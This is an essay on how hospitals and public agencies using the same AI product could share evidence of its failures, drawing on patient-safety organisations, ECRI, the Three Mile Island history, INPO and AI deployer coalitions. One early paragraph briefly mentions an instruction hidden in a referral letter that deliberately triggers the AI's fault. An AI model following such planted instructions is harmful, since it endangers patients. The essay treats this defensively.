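The MS-ISAC community already has a small version of this problem. In September 2026, CIS started a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find security flaws and decide which to fix first, according to StateScoop. Suppose a city uses the technology and it wrongly rates a serious flaw as harmless. The city would want to warn others through MS-ISAC, but CIS, which runs MS-ISAC, is also OpenAI's partner. CIS has good reason to pass the warning on, since it wants to learn how useful AI is. It would still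 be wise to agree on a procedure before the first such case, because negotiating one with OpenAI would be harder just after its product had failed.

SAFE's draft addresses part of this with a promise that no single vendor or industry segment will control its findings. That wouldn't stop several vendors from voting together to soften a report, since each may expect to be the subject of one someday. A deployers' network could give vendors no vote on alerts.

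Excluding vendors altogether would be a mistake, because they can supply logs, an explanation and a fix, which a centre cannot expect from an attacker. A false report also harms a vendor more than a wrongly listed address harms an attacker, because the vendor could lose contracts over a fault caused by one hospital's own instruction. The network should send the vendor the script without the hospital's name, and attach any reply to the alert.

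However, the vendor shouldn't be able to delay the alert. Security researchers often give a software company weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publish it, because attackers can also use the published information. Telling forty hospitals that their note-taker confuses old and new doses doesn't create that danger. The hospitals can start checking their records immediately, and each week of delay leaves more patients on the wrong dose. If somebody could trigger the fault deliberately, as with the instruction hidden in a referral letter, the network should follow the security custom and limit the details it shares until the vendor has a fix.

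Failure evidence also stays useful for longer than most threat information. An attacker can move the fake login page to a new address within hours, so banks benefit from software that blocks addresses automatically and analysts who work through the night. The note-taker will probably keep making the same mistake until the vendor changes the product. A network of deployers can therefore manage with a few analysts working office hours, as long as somebody is on call for failures that could kill someone.

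## How hospital patient-safety networks work

Hospitals in the United States have networks that deal with mistakes in ordinary care. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called for a national system for reporting medical errors and learning from them. Congress later passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organisations (PSOs).

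A hospital that joins a patient safety organisation (PSO) sends it reports of things that went wrong, and the PSO analyses the reports and advises its members. A PSO may be a company, a non-profit or a public body, but not a health insurer, a regulator or a body that licenses or accredits hospitals. Membership is voluntary. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act generally prevents what a hospital prepares for its PSO from being used in court.

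The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the official list of patient safety organizations (PSOs). PSOs get no federal money for this work, and AHRQ cannot require them to pass on what they collect. In 2023 there were 108 PSOs, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). Of these, 44 told AHRQ that they worked with hospitals. The median PSO in that group served 47 hospitals, and the largest served 946.

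### From the ward to an alert

A pharmacist who questions a wrong warfarin dose fills in the hospital's incident form, and the safety team investigates. If the hospital belongs to a patient safety organization (PSO), the team can then send the PSO an account of what happened. The patient's medical record doesn't count as protected material under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, so the team would normally write a separate description.

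AHRQ publishes standard definitions and forms, called the Common Formats, so that analysts can count reports from different hospitals together. Cases that fit none of the standard types go under "other". One hospital told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it put as many as half of its events there, and one PSO said the figure was as high as 80% (*Patient Safety Organizations*, 2019). The warfarin case would probably go under a standard type, medication error, alongside many wrong doses that had nothing to do with software. An analyst could then learn only from the free text that an AI note-taker wrote the draft.

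The PSO's analysts may help the hospital trace the error to its causes, and they look for similar reports from other members. If they find something others should know, they send an alert. One hospital told the inspector general that its PSO had warned members about a malfunctioning medical device, and that it then found the device and resolved the problem.

PSOs also hold "safe tables", confidential meetings at which staff from several hospitals discuss what has gone wrong. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it started them. It found that providers who hesitate to submit a written report "will talk in a protected environment". Deployers of an AI product could copy this at almost no cost. A monthly one-hour call between hospitals using the same AI note-taker would take them much less effort than filling in a form with eleven fields, and an analyst on the call could write down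 the details.

### The missing national picture

A PSO can also send its reports to a national database, the Network of Patient Safety Databases. A contractor first removes anything that identifies patients or hospitals. The contractor was ready to receive reports in 2012, but by 2017 it had released nothing to the database, because removing the identifying details also removed much of what made the reports useful. The public website opened in June 2019.

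In 2022 only 3 of the 44 PSOs that work with hospitals sent any data to the database, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO says it collects 500,000 a year. Only about half of the 44 use the Common Formats, which the database requires, and some of those have modified them. Experts told the inspector general that the database mostly yields broad trends, such as how often each type of event occurs. Such trends could show that medication errors were rising without identifying a product.

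This gap matters for rare failures because hospitals with the same AI tool may belong to different PSOs. Suppose that, of the forty hospitals using the discharge-letter tool that omits one penicillin allergy in 20,000 letters, 24 are split evenly among four PSOs and the other 16 belong to none. If staff notice and report a tenth of the omissions, each PSO has about a 4% chance of receiving three or more reports in a year. If the four PSOs combined their reports, the chance would be about 55%.

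To get around some of these obstacles, the HHS inspector general suggests a federated data model, in which each organisation runs the same search on its own records and sends back only the result. This would work well for detecting AI failures. A network could ask every hospital to compare the doses in its AI-drafted notes with the prescriptions written the same day, then report how many notes it compared and how many disagreed. The network could then calculate how often they disagree without any patient's record leaving the hospital. AHRQ accepted the inspector general's recommendation to use such technology more, but had not carried it out when the inspector general last updated its list. The next update is due in March 2027.

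### Compulsory reporting in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania requires hospitals, outpatient surgery centres, birthing centres and abortion facilities to report to a state system. They must report both "serious events", which kill a patient or cause an unexpected injury that needs further care, and "incidents", which do neither. The Patient Safety Authority, a state agency with no regulatory powers, analyses the reports, publishes what it learns and sends regional advisers to help facilities.

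The system received 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6% more than the year before (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). Incidents made up 96% of them. Hospitals filed 32 reports for every 1,000 days that patients spent in their beds. Jones, who directs the Authority's research, says in Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that an increase more often means better reporting than more errors. The same is likely to be true of a network for AI failures, so a rise in reports during its first few years would be a good sign.

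Harmless incidents give analysts something to compare the harmful ones with. The Authority found that falls around the time of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as other falls in hospital. It could not have calculated this from injuries alone. Similarly, a network that accepted only reports of harmful AI errors could not tell which kinds of error were most likely to cause harm.

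A shared fault can easily escape notice, as it did in a case described by the Patient Safety Authority (2025). A nurse on a Sunday night shift found that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit, and none arrived. The alarms had failed across the whole hospital, but nobody on the other units had noticed, so the lack of complaints from them was not evidence that their pagers worked. Engineers had the alarms working again by half past midnight. The nurse checked for a shared fault by hand, while a network uses a script to do this.

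### ECRI investigates the product

ECRI, an American non-profit that evaluates medical devices, has run its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report problems with devices or other technology confidentially and for free. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, health providers and regulators a hazard report with advice on reducing the risk.

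In August 2026, ECRI opened a reporting pathway for AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). It accepts suspected errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, including those caught before they reached a patient, so both the wrong dose and the missing allergy would qualify. ECRI separately runs a patient safety organisation (PSO), which has gathered more than 8 million reports of all kinds.

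| | PSO | Pennsylvania | ECRI's Problem Reporting Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers that choose to join | Facilities in the state, by law | Any provider or clinician who chooses to |
| **What analysts study** | Events at member hospitals | Events across the state | The suspected product |
| **Who gets the findings** | Mainly members | Facilities in the state, and readers of the Authority's publications | The sender, and for a safety risk also manufacturers, providers and regulators |
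| **Main weakness for AI failures** | Reports are split among many PSOs | Customers in other states are outside it | Somebody has to suspect the product first |

ECRI's design is closest to what deployers of an AI product need. ECRI can start testing after one report, whereas a PSO or a state agency may have to wait for several similar reports before it suspects a pattern. ECRI also warns hospitals and the manufacturer at the same time, so the manufacturer doesn't decide whether customers hear about the fault.

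But AI products will be harder for ECRI to investigate than most devices. An engineer can take apart a faulty infusion pump, but the note-taker runs on the vendor's servers and may have changed by the time anyone tests it. ECRI will often need the hospital's script and settings, and sometimes the vendor's help. The PSO and ECRI models would also work well together, since ECRI could use a pattern in a PSO's reports to decide which product to test.

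### What members think of PSOs

The inspector general asked a random sample of general hospitals about PSOs in 2018, and 474 replied. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 59% of such hospitals worked with one. Those hospitals were very positive:

| Hospitals that work with a PSO | Share |
|---|---|
| Find it valuable | 97% |
| Say its feedback has helped prevent future events | 80% |
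| Say its feedback has helped them understand causes | 72% |
| Believe its feedback has measurably improved safety | 63% |

These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to join and had not left, and the inspector general did not check them. Nationally, about 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in 2008, when PSOs were getting started, and 25% did in 2018. PSOs may still have prevented much harm, particularly as most members had belonged for five years or less, but a large national effect is hard to see in these figures. The inspector general concluded in 2025 that the programme had helped some hospitals and health systems but had fallen short nationally.

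Among hospitals that had not joined a PSO, 97% gave overlap with other safety work as a reason and 87% gave the workload. Most already worked on safety with another outside body. The leader of one PSO complained in the 2025 study that members already report patients' falls to the federal agency that runs Medicare, but the PSO needs "an entirely different set of data" to learn how to prevent them. Hospitals would have the same objection to a new AI network that asked them to fill in another form. The network would do better to take reports from a PSO or the hospital's own incident system, then phone the hospital for anything missing.

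### How much harm hospitals notice

A network can't pass on an event that the hospital never recorded. To measure what proportion of harm hospitals record, the inspector general checked whether their systems contained the cases that its own reviews had identified among Medicare patients.

Incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed hospital patients discharged in October 2008, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Staff did not think 61% of the events were reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

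The inspector general's July 2025 update found 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Some of the drop from the earlier 86% may come from the method, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance.

The main reason hospitals missed events was still that staff did not think the patient had been harmed, which accounted for 46% of missed cases, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Only 8% of missed events were ones that staff said their systems should have caught, TechTarget reports. Definitions of harm varied so widely that one hospital might require staff to report an event that another would ignore. The HHS Office of Inspector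 General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and that even fewer led to improvements.

Most captured events also stay inside the hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 captured events. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and the hospitals reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the remaining 79 so that others could learn from them.

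If hospitals capture 51% of harm events and report 12 in every 94 of those to somebody outside, only about 6.5% of harm events are reported outside the hospital, so the 10% capture rate assumed for missing allergies was optimistic. At 6.5%, the forty hospitals' chance of seeing three or more reports in a year would fall from 86% to about 60%, even if every report reached the same network. Near misses are probably reported even less often, because staff often fail to report an event when they think nobody was harmed.

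### The few AI reports so far

In October 2025, the Patient Safety Authority published a short preliminary study of AI in Pennsylvania's reports. The study examined a "limited sample" of reports in which AI had either caused an event or helped to prevent or detect one. The Authority did not publish the sample's size or explain how it chose the reports, so nobody can calculate a rate from the study. It says only that it found "very few" reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor.

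The AI systems in the sample mostly watched for patients getting out of bed, interpreted data from patient monitors, read scans and X-rays, or took dictation for notes. In most reports the AI had helped, often by spotting something on an image that a human reader had missed. In other reports, it correctly predicted that a patient was about to leave the bed, but staff could not get there before the patient fell. In the few cases where AI contributed to the problem, it had misread an image, or a new monitoring program had produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

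The reports are not good evidence that AI catches more errors than it causes, because they are more likely to mention AI when it catches an error. If AI spots a fracture that a radiologist missed, the report will almost certainly mention the AI, since that is how the error was found. But if a doctor signs a note in which AI has entered the wrong dose, the report may mention only the doctor. The Authority warns that its data may understate how often AI is involved.

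ECRI's survey suggests that wrong AI outputs are fairly common. Most of its 124 respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. AI note-takers were the tools respondents encountered most often (37%).

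The survey was so small that the 31% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if ECRI had picked the respondents at random. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to answer. Most respondents' jobs involve knowing what goes wrong in a hospital, yet 35% could not say whether they had seen an AI tool make a mistake.

People who check the drafts find far more errors than the handful reported in Pennsylvania. At an event co-hosted by Duke Health, Ratwani of MedStar Health said that his organisation's evaluations of AI note-takers found multiple errors in each patient encounter, Healthcare Innovation reports. Some drafts left out critical information and others included things that didn't belong, though many of the errors must be trivial.

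### Why staff don't report AI errors

Many errors go unrecognised, such as a wrong dose of warfarin that looks normal. Some come to light only much later. If a doctor follows a poor recommendation from the software and the patient gets worse a month afterwards, staff have little reason to suspect the software.

Staff who do notice an error may not know that AI was involved. A nurse who reads a monitor or a summary has no reason to know how the software produced it. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, said at the same event that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system, according to Healthcare Innovation. Training would help a little, but it would be better not to depend on the nurse's knowledge. A hospital knows which AI products it has bought and where it uses them, so it could set up the incident form to automatically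 list the products that had contributed to the patient's record that day.

The form may also have no field for AI. The Patient Safety Authority has asked staff in Pennsylvania to write "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description, along with the software's name, so that its analysts can find the report. In Medicare's 2026 payment scheme for doctors, one of the improvement activities is to add a field for "AI-attributable events", including near misses, to the reporting system, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*.

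That activity defines AI to include any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. This would include the simple drug-interaction warnings that hospitals have used for decades, but could leave out a note-taking tool, which arguably supports paperwork rather than decisions. A field for the product's name would avoid the argument, because analysts could decide later whether the product uses AI. It would also give other customers the information they need.

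Clinicians may also not regard an AI error as a reportable event. Jones asks in Patient Safety Beat whether a doctor who rightly ignores a bad recommendation should report it, and suspects that many see this as a normal part of working with AI. Their view is reasonable, because reporting every error would be impossible. If each of the 10,000 notes a hospital produces in a month contained two errors, the hospital would have 20,000 errors to report. All the facilities in Pennsylvania together file about 27,000 reports a month on all subjects.

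A network has to tell staff which errors to report. It could ask for individual reports only of errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, that might have changed a patient's treatment. Members could count other errors in a fixed number of notes each month and send in the totals.

Patients could also help find errors. The patient on warfarin was in the room when the doctor reduced the dose to 3 mg, and may be the only other person who knows that the note is wrong. But most of the five PSOs interviewed for the inspector general's 2025 study said they did not accept reports from patients, partly because they were unsure whether the Act protects such reports. A hospital can still ask patients to read their notes and can then file its own report.

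### What the Joint Commission recommends

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health providers and technology companies, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance advises hospitals to treat near misses and harm involving AI like other patient safety events. Hospitals should record them in their own incident systems and send confidential, "blinded" reports, which hide the hospital's identity, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons with others. The guidance suggests using PSOs and other existing channels, and mentions a Health AI Registry that the Coalition was planning. It also advises hospitals to report errors to vendors and agree on how vendors will tell them about updates that might call for a fresh check.

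The guidance clearly supports horizontal sharing, and it comes from a body that hospitals listen to. Its examples of what to report include a major drop in performance after an update, which many hospitals would otherwise treat as an IT complaint. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't list what a report should contain, so a hospital could follow it faithfully without naming the product.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. According to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), the standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The 2025 guidance had a separate heading for blinded reporting, but the certification does not. The certification also doesn't assess individual AI products, as 24x7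 notes, so a hospital's certification isn't evidence that its note-taker gets doses right.

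## User groups, owners' groups and communities of practice

Hospital staff know a lot about their AI tools that they never report on an incident form. A pharmacist may suspect that the AI note-taker got worse after the last update, or a clinic may have switched off a setting that kept causing trouble. Staff mostly share this knowledge by talking to people who do the same work.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger used the term "community of practice" for a group whose members learn through shared work. In *Situated Learning* (1991), they studied midwives, tailors, naval navigators, butchers and recovering alcoholics. Newcomers learned mainly by taking part and listening to experienced people, and formal teaching often played little part. The anthropologist Julian Orr later found that technicians who repaired Xerox copiers also learned from one another, by swapping stories about faults that their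 manuals didn't cover.

Here is what staff from several hospitals might tell one another about the note-taker on a monthly call:

| Remark on the call | Why it rarely gets into a report |
|---|---|
| Doctors should repeat the new dose at the end of the consultation | It is a workaround, and nothing has gone wrong today |
| The drafts seem worse since the November update | It is a suspicion without an example |
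| Leave the medication list disconnected until somebody has cleaned it up | It is advice about a setting |
| The vendor only took us seriously once we sent a script | It is about the vendor's support staff, not the product |

Such talk matters more for AI than for much other hospital equipment. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that patients and their families are often the first to detect harm, but that many clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. Staff therefore have to notice the harm instead.

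User-group calls are an unreliable way to share evidence of failures. Nobody counts how often members mention a fault, and hospitals that miss a call don't hear the warnings. A popular workaround may not work, and if it does, it can hide the fault. Doctors who have learned to repeat the dose aloud stop seeing errors and so stop reporting them, and a newly hired doctor who doesn't know the workaround may sign the wrong dose. The analyst who takes notes on the call should therefore also test the suspicions that members raise.

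### The valve at Davis-Besse

The nuclear power industry offers the closest model of operators sharing evidence about one design, a practice that began after they had failed to share such evidence. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to relieve it, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water turned to steam and pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. The tank's gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps.

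They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, which stopped the leak. The plant was running at only 9% power and suffered no serious consequences, according to the President's Commission that investigated the later accident at Three Mile Island.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood the danger. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly suggested that the company tell its customers when to leave the emergency pumps running. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a more senior engineer, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Staff who dealt with customers worried that the advice might cause other problems. They asked for an answer and were still waiting when the accident happened.

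An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was buying reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, also spotted the problem, worked out why the gauge misled operators and sent the company the analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also investigated Davis-Besse. Yet neither the company nor the NRC told other utilities what operators should do.

On 28 March 1979 the same thing happened in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this time at nearly full power. The relief valve stuck open, the gauge showed plenty of water, and the operators cut back the pumps. Nobody closed the backup valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

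Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls seeing an explanation of the Three Mile Island accident on television that Saturday and realising that the valve had stuck open. He could not believe that the staff there did not know what had happened at Davis-Besse.

### Why the warning got lost

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company had not told its customers. Nine of its reactors were running in the United States at the time, so the average was one failure per reactor. Operators at a plant that had seen one failure could easily have blamed a bad valve.

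The company had a procedure for safety concerns. According to records of the NRC's investigation, its staff raised about 20 a year before the accident, and only about one in five turned out to be reportable. A department used to dismissing four concerns out of five could easily be slow to act on a real one. An AI vendor's support desk probably dismisses a much larger share.

The law already required suppliers to have procedures for evaluating faults or informing customers about them. The regulator, the NRC, told Babcock & Wilcox in a *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) that the company appeared to have broken this rule. But the memos suggest confusion and delay more than a plan to hide the danger. So a vendor can fail to warn its customers even when its own engineers want to.

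A phone call between the two plants might have helped, but it might also have been too reassuring. Derivan's crew could have described the misleading gauge, but they would also have said that the plant came through undamaged. It took Dunn's analysis to show what the same mistake would do at full power. Neither the operators' account nor the engineer's warning reached the other owners, who needed both.

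### What the nuclear industry built

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, and members' dues pay for it. Plants send INPO reports of events, including minor ones. Its analysts look for events that could happen at other plants and send them to all members, with recommendations if the event is serious enough.

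INPO then checks whether plants have acted. About every two years, a team visits each plant and evaluates, among other things, how it has used other plants' experience. The team includes staff on loan from other plants, who tell their hosts how they do the job and take ideas home, so the visits also work as a community of practice. Few networks outside the nuclear industry check what their members do with an alert. A hospital network could do so with little effort by asking each member, three months after a warning about wrong doses, how many old notes it had searched and what it had found.

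Owners' groups bring together utilities with reactors from the same maker. After Three Mile Island, the groups for Babcock & Wilcox, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and General Electric reactors worked on new emergency guidelines. These let operators respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first working out what had broken. An owners' group can study problems in more detail than INPO because its members have the same pumps, valves and gauges. It can also hire the maker's engineers to work on questions its members choose.

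A network for AI deployers could divide the work in the same way. Users of one note-taker would form a small group to compare settings and run scripts, and a central body would pass on anything that might affect other products, such as a fault in the underlying model.

Even this system has missed a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The industry had known for years that such leaks corrode steel and had circulated warnings, but the plant didn't act properly on the information it had.

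### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees explains why utilities put up with INPO's inspections and criticism. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and bring new rules for all of them. A careful company could therefore lose its investment because of a careless one. This gave each utility a selfish reason to help the others and to put pressure on the weakest.

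INPO puts that pressure on chief executives directly. It gives each plant a confidential grade, and the chief executives discuss performance at a meeting with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores its peers. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives soon left.

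Rees, drawing on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement after it. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and people in the industry had an interest in presenting self-regulation as a success.

Hospitals that use the same AI note-taker are much less exposed to each other's failures than the nuclear utilities were. A wrong dose at one hospital will not close the others, and most patients will never hear about it. Free-riding is therefore harder to overcome than it was for the utilities. Public agencies and banks may be more like the utilities. If one city's benefits software wrongly cuts off thousands of families, councils elsewhere may cancel the same product. A regulator that finds bias in one bank's credit-scoring tool will probably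 look at the other banks that use it.

Sharing was also easier for the utilities because there were only a few dozen of them, and in 1979 most had a local monopoly, so they had few customers to lose to one another. A community of AI deployers will have to rely less on fear of a shared disaster and more on regular benefits to members, such as learning about a setting that saves them trouble.

### Four coalitions of AI deployers

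Four American groups bring together organisations that deploy AI, one for public agencies and three for health care. None has published a failure report that names a product, though members may well name products to each other in private.

| Group | Who belongs | Who pays | Are vendors inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | Mainly public agencies | The City of San José at first, volunteers and a foundation | Yes, but not in procurement work |
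| Health AI Partnership | Health systems, with academic and legal partners | Mainly grants | Health systems lead it |
| Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) | Health systems, companies and professional bodies | Founders' pledges, membership fees and revenue from some start-ups | Yes, about three-quarters of members |
| Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) | Health systems | Not public. Microsoft supplies technology | Microsoft is a partner |

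The GovAI Coalition looks most like an owners' group. San José started it in November 2023 with about 50 agencies, and it now has more than 3,000 members from over 900, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. In April 2026 the city council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit, which it expected to take about nine months. Public officials will fill the board. San José Spotlight reports that the Packard Foundation is paying for the change with a $150,000 grant, and that other foundations had been reluctant to give money while a city was in charge. Volunteers have done most of the coalition's work until now.

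Members of the GovAI Coalition mostly exchange documents, such as model policies, contract terms and training guides. By August 2025 they had also shared more than 50 descriptions of how governments use AI and over 100 purchasing contracts that other agencies could join, according to the coalition's slides. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) describes an online hub for such contracts. These materials help an agency choose and buy a product, but are less useful for finding out whether a product it already has is making mistakes.

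The GovAI Coalition is still far from sharing failures among its members. Its *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template that agencies can adapt, has no step for alerting other members who use the same product, although it lists "other incident response teams" among the people an agency may need to contact. Under the plan, an agency keeps its incident records in a system that only its own response team can open. Staff should consult lawyers and public affairs officers before they communicate with outsiders, and "exercise caution" about what they share.

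The template also borrows a narrow definition of "near harm" from the AI Incident Database. A case counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm and nobody had put it there for that purpose. If a city's translation tool gets an emergency shelter's address wrong and the employee whose job is to check translations corrects it, the case doesn't count, because the check worked as intended. Most of the near misses that another city could learn from are of this kind. Adding a line to the template that tells the response team to send other users the product's name and an example would do more for sharing than another model policy.

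Some agencies also doubt that they are allowed to compare vendors. Portland's procurement staff advised that vetting AI vendors jointly can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The GovAI Coalition replied that it had heard everything from "no legal issues" to "this cannot be done", and that the answer depended on what an agency asked for and how. Reporting that a product got an address wrong is different from scoring bidders, but a cautious official may avoid doing even that when unsure what the law allows.

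US federal agencies have the same gap on a larger scale. They more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The Government Accountability Office called on them to gather what they learn from buying it in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026).

### Health care's three groups

CHAI has the largest membership in health care. Its *Who we are* gives a figure of nearly 3,000 organisations, of which 218, or about 7%, are health systems. Hospitals helped to found CHAI but are a small minority of its members.

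CHAI has also changed direction several times. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes its plan for a national network of laboratories to test AI products before hospitals bought them. CHAI dropped the plan in 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said hospitals cared more about monitoring products already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had said it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals that each pay for similar checks on the same product have a good financial reason to pool the results.

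CHAI did plan something like this. Eleven health systems would agree on common measures and publish how each product performed at their sites, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Anderson said that health systems had no place yet to share such information. CHAI opened a trial version of its registry to founding partners in late 2025, and its *Building Trust Together* promised access for more members in early 2026. *Building Trust Together* describes the registry as a place for model cards, which are summaries that vendors fill in about their own products, and for a common process for assessing new tools. The description does not mention performance results from hospitals, and neither do CHAI's announcements up to October 2026, which mainly concerned playbooks and new work groups.

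Such results would be useful, but they wouldn't replace reports. A letter-drafting tool that omits one allergy in 20,000 would still score over 99.99% on allergies, so a hospital comparing products by their scores would have no reason to investigate further.

The Health AI Partnership is smaller and more practical. Duke Health and several partners started it in 2021. It has produced guides to the decisions a hospital faces when adopting an AI tool, based on interviews with people who had made those decisions. It also pairs experienced health systems with clinics that have few technical staff. This is close to what Lave and Wenger described as a community of practice, though the partnership's published work is more about good practice than about failures of particular products.

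The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) came closest to promising direct sharing between user organisations. When Microsoft and 16 health systems announced it in March 2024, they said it would help create a federated registry of AI outcomes, including safety, for organisations to share among themselves. There is no public sign that members have shared product failures through TRAIN.

For some hospitals, a paid discussion group may be more useful than any of these. The Association of American Medical Colleges and the consultancy Manatt Health ran the *Digital Health and AI Health System Learning Collaborative* (2025), which invited leaders from up to 30 health systems to exchange "best practices (and failures)". They met for about two hours a month from January to November. New systems paid $20,000, or roughly $900 an hour, plus a site visit. A large hospital group can easily afford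 that, but a rural hospital probably can't. The people on the call were also leaders rather than the pharmacists who notice wrong doses.

### Vendor-run and independent forums

Many software vendors run forums for their customers. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, has a private website where customers' staff can ask questions, and holds a large annual meeting. Other user groups are independent of the vendor. Customers who had ordered IBM's 704 computer founded SHARE in 1955 to exchange programs and press IBM for improvements, and it still meets. Users of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with lethal software faults, also formed their own group.

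| | Forum run by the vendor | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderation** | The vendor's staff can close or delete a thread, or the whole forum | Members make the rules, but volunteer moderators may be slow |
| **Access to engineers** | Often good, if the vendor assigns engineers to answer | Depends on an invitation or a paid agreement |
| **Candour** | The vendor can see who is complaining | Easier, especially when the vendor is absent |
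| **Reach** | Usually open to every customer | Has to recruit them one by one |

A vendor can weaken a warning without deleting it. Its staff can ask the hospital that posted the warning to move the discussion to a private support ticket, for the good reason that the details may identify a patient, but the other hospitals in the group then never see the outcome. Customers can reduce this risk by asking for a rule that whoever takes a problem into private support posts the outcome in the original thread.

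A vendor's forum can reach more customers than an independent group, but they report failures less candidly there. In the missing-allergies example, if all forty hospitals use the vendor's forum but post only a third of the failures they would report to an independent group, there is about a 22% chance that they will post three or more in a year. If an independent group has recruited only fifteen of the forty but hears about everything they would report, the chance is 27%. With all forty reporting that candidly, it would be 86%. Deployers should therefore use the vendor's forum to find other customers and invite them to an independent group.

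### Whether to let the vendor in

An engineer who hears about the wrong doses on a customers' call can ask for the script that afternoon and may recognise the cause at once. A report through the support desk could easily take three weeks longer to reach the same engineer. At eight wrong doses a month across the forty hospitals, the delay would mean five or six more wrong doses. The engineer can also correct a false rumour, or tell members that their favourite workaround makes things worse. Three Mile Island supports this argument, since Dunn and Kelly understood the danger better than most of the people who ran the reactors.

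The case against letting vendors attend user group meetings is that people speak differently in front of a supplier that will set the price of their next contract, and nobody can measure what they leave out. Vendors may also use the meeting to sell. A large vendor may become so important to the group's budget that organisers avoid offending it without being asked.

Critics of CHAI complained that big technology companies had too much influence in the group and could use it to keep out smaller rivals. In October 2025 the deputy head of the US health department, Jim O'Neill, called it a potential "cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon later left, but Anderson said that no health provider did. Nobody has shown that the companies suppressed a failure report, but people who suspect that vendors control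 a group may distrust it when it clears a vendor's product.

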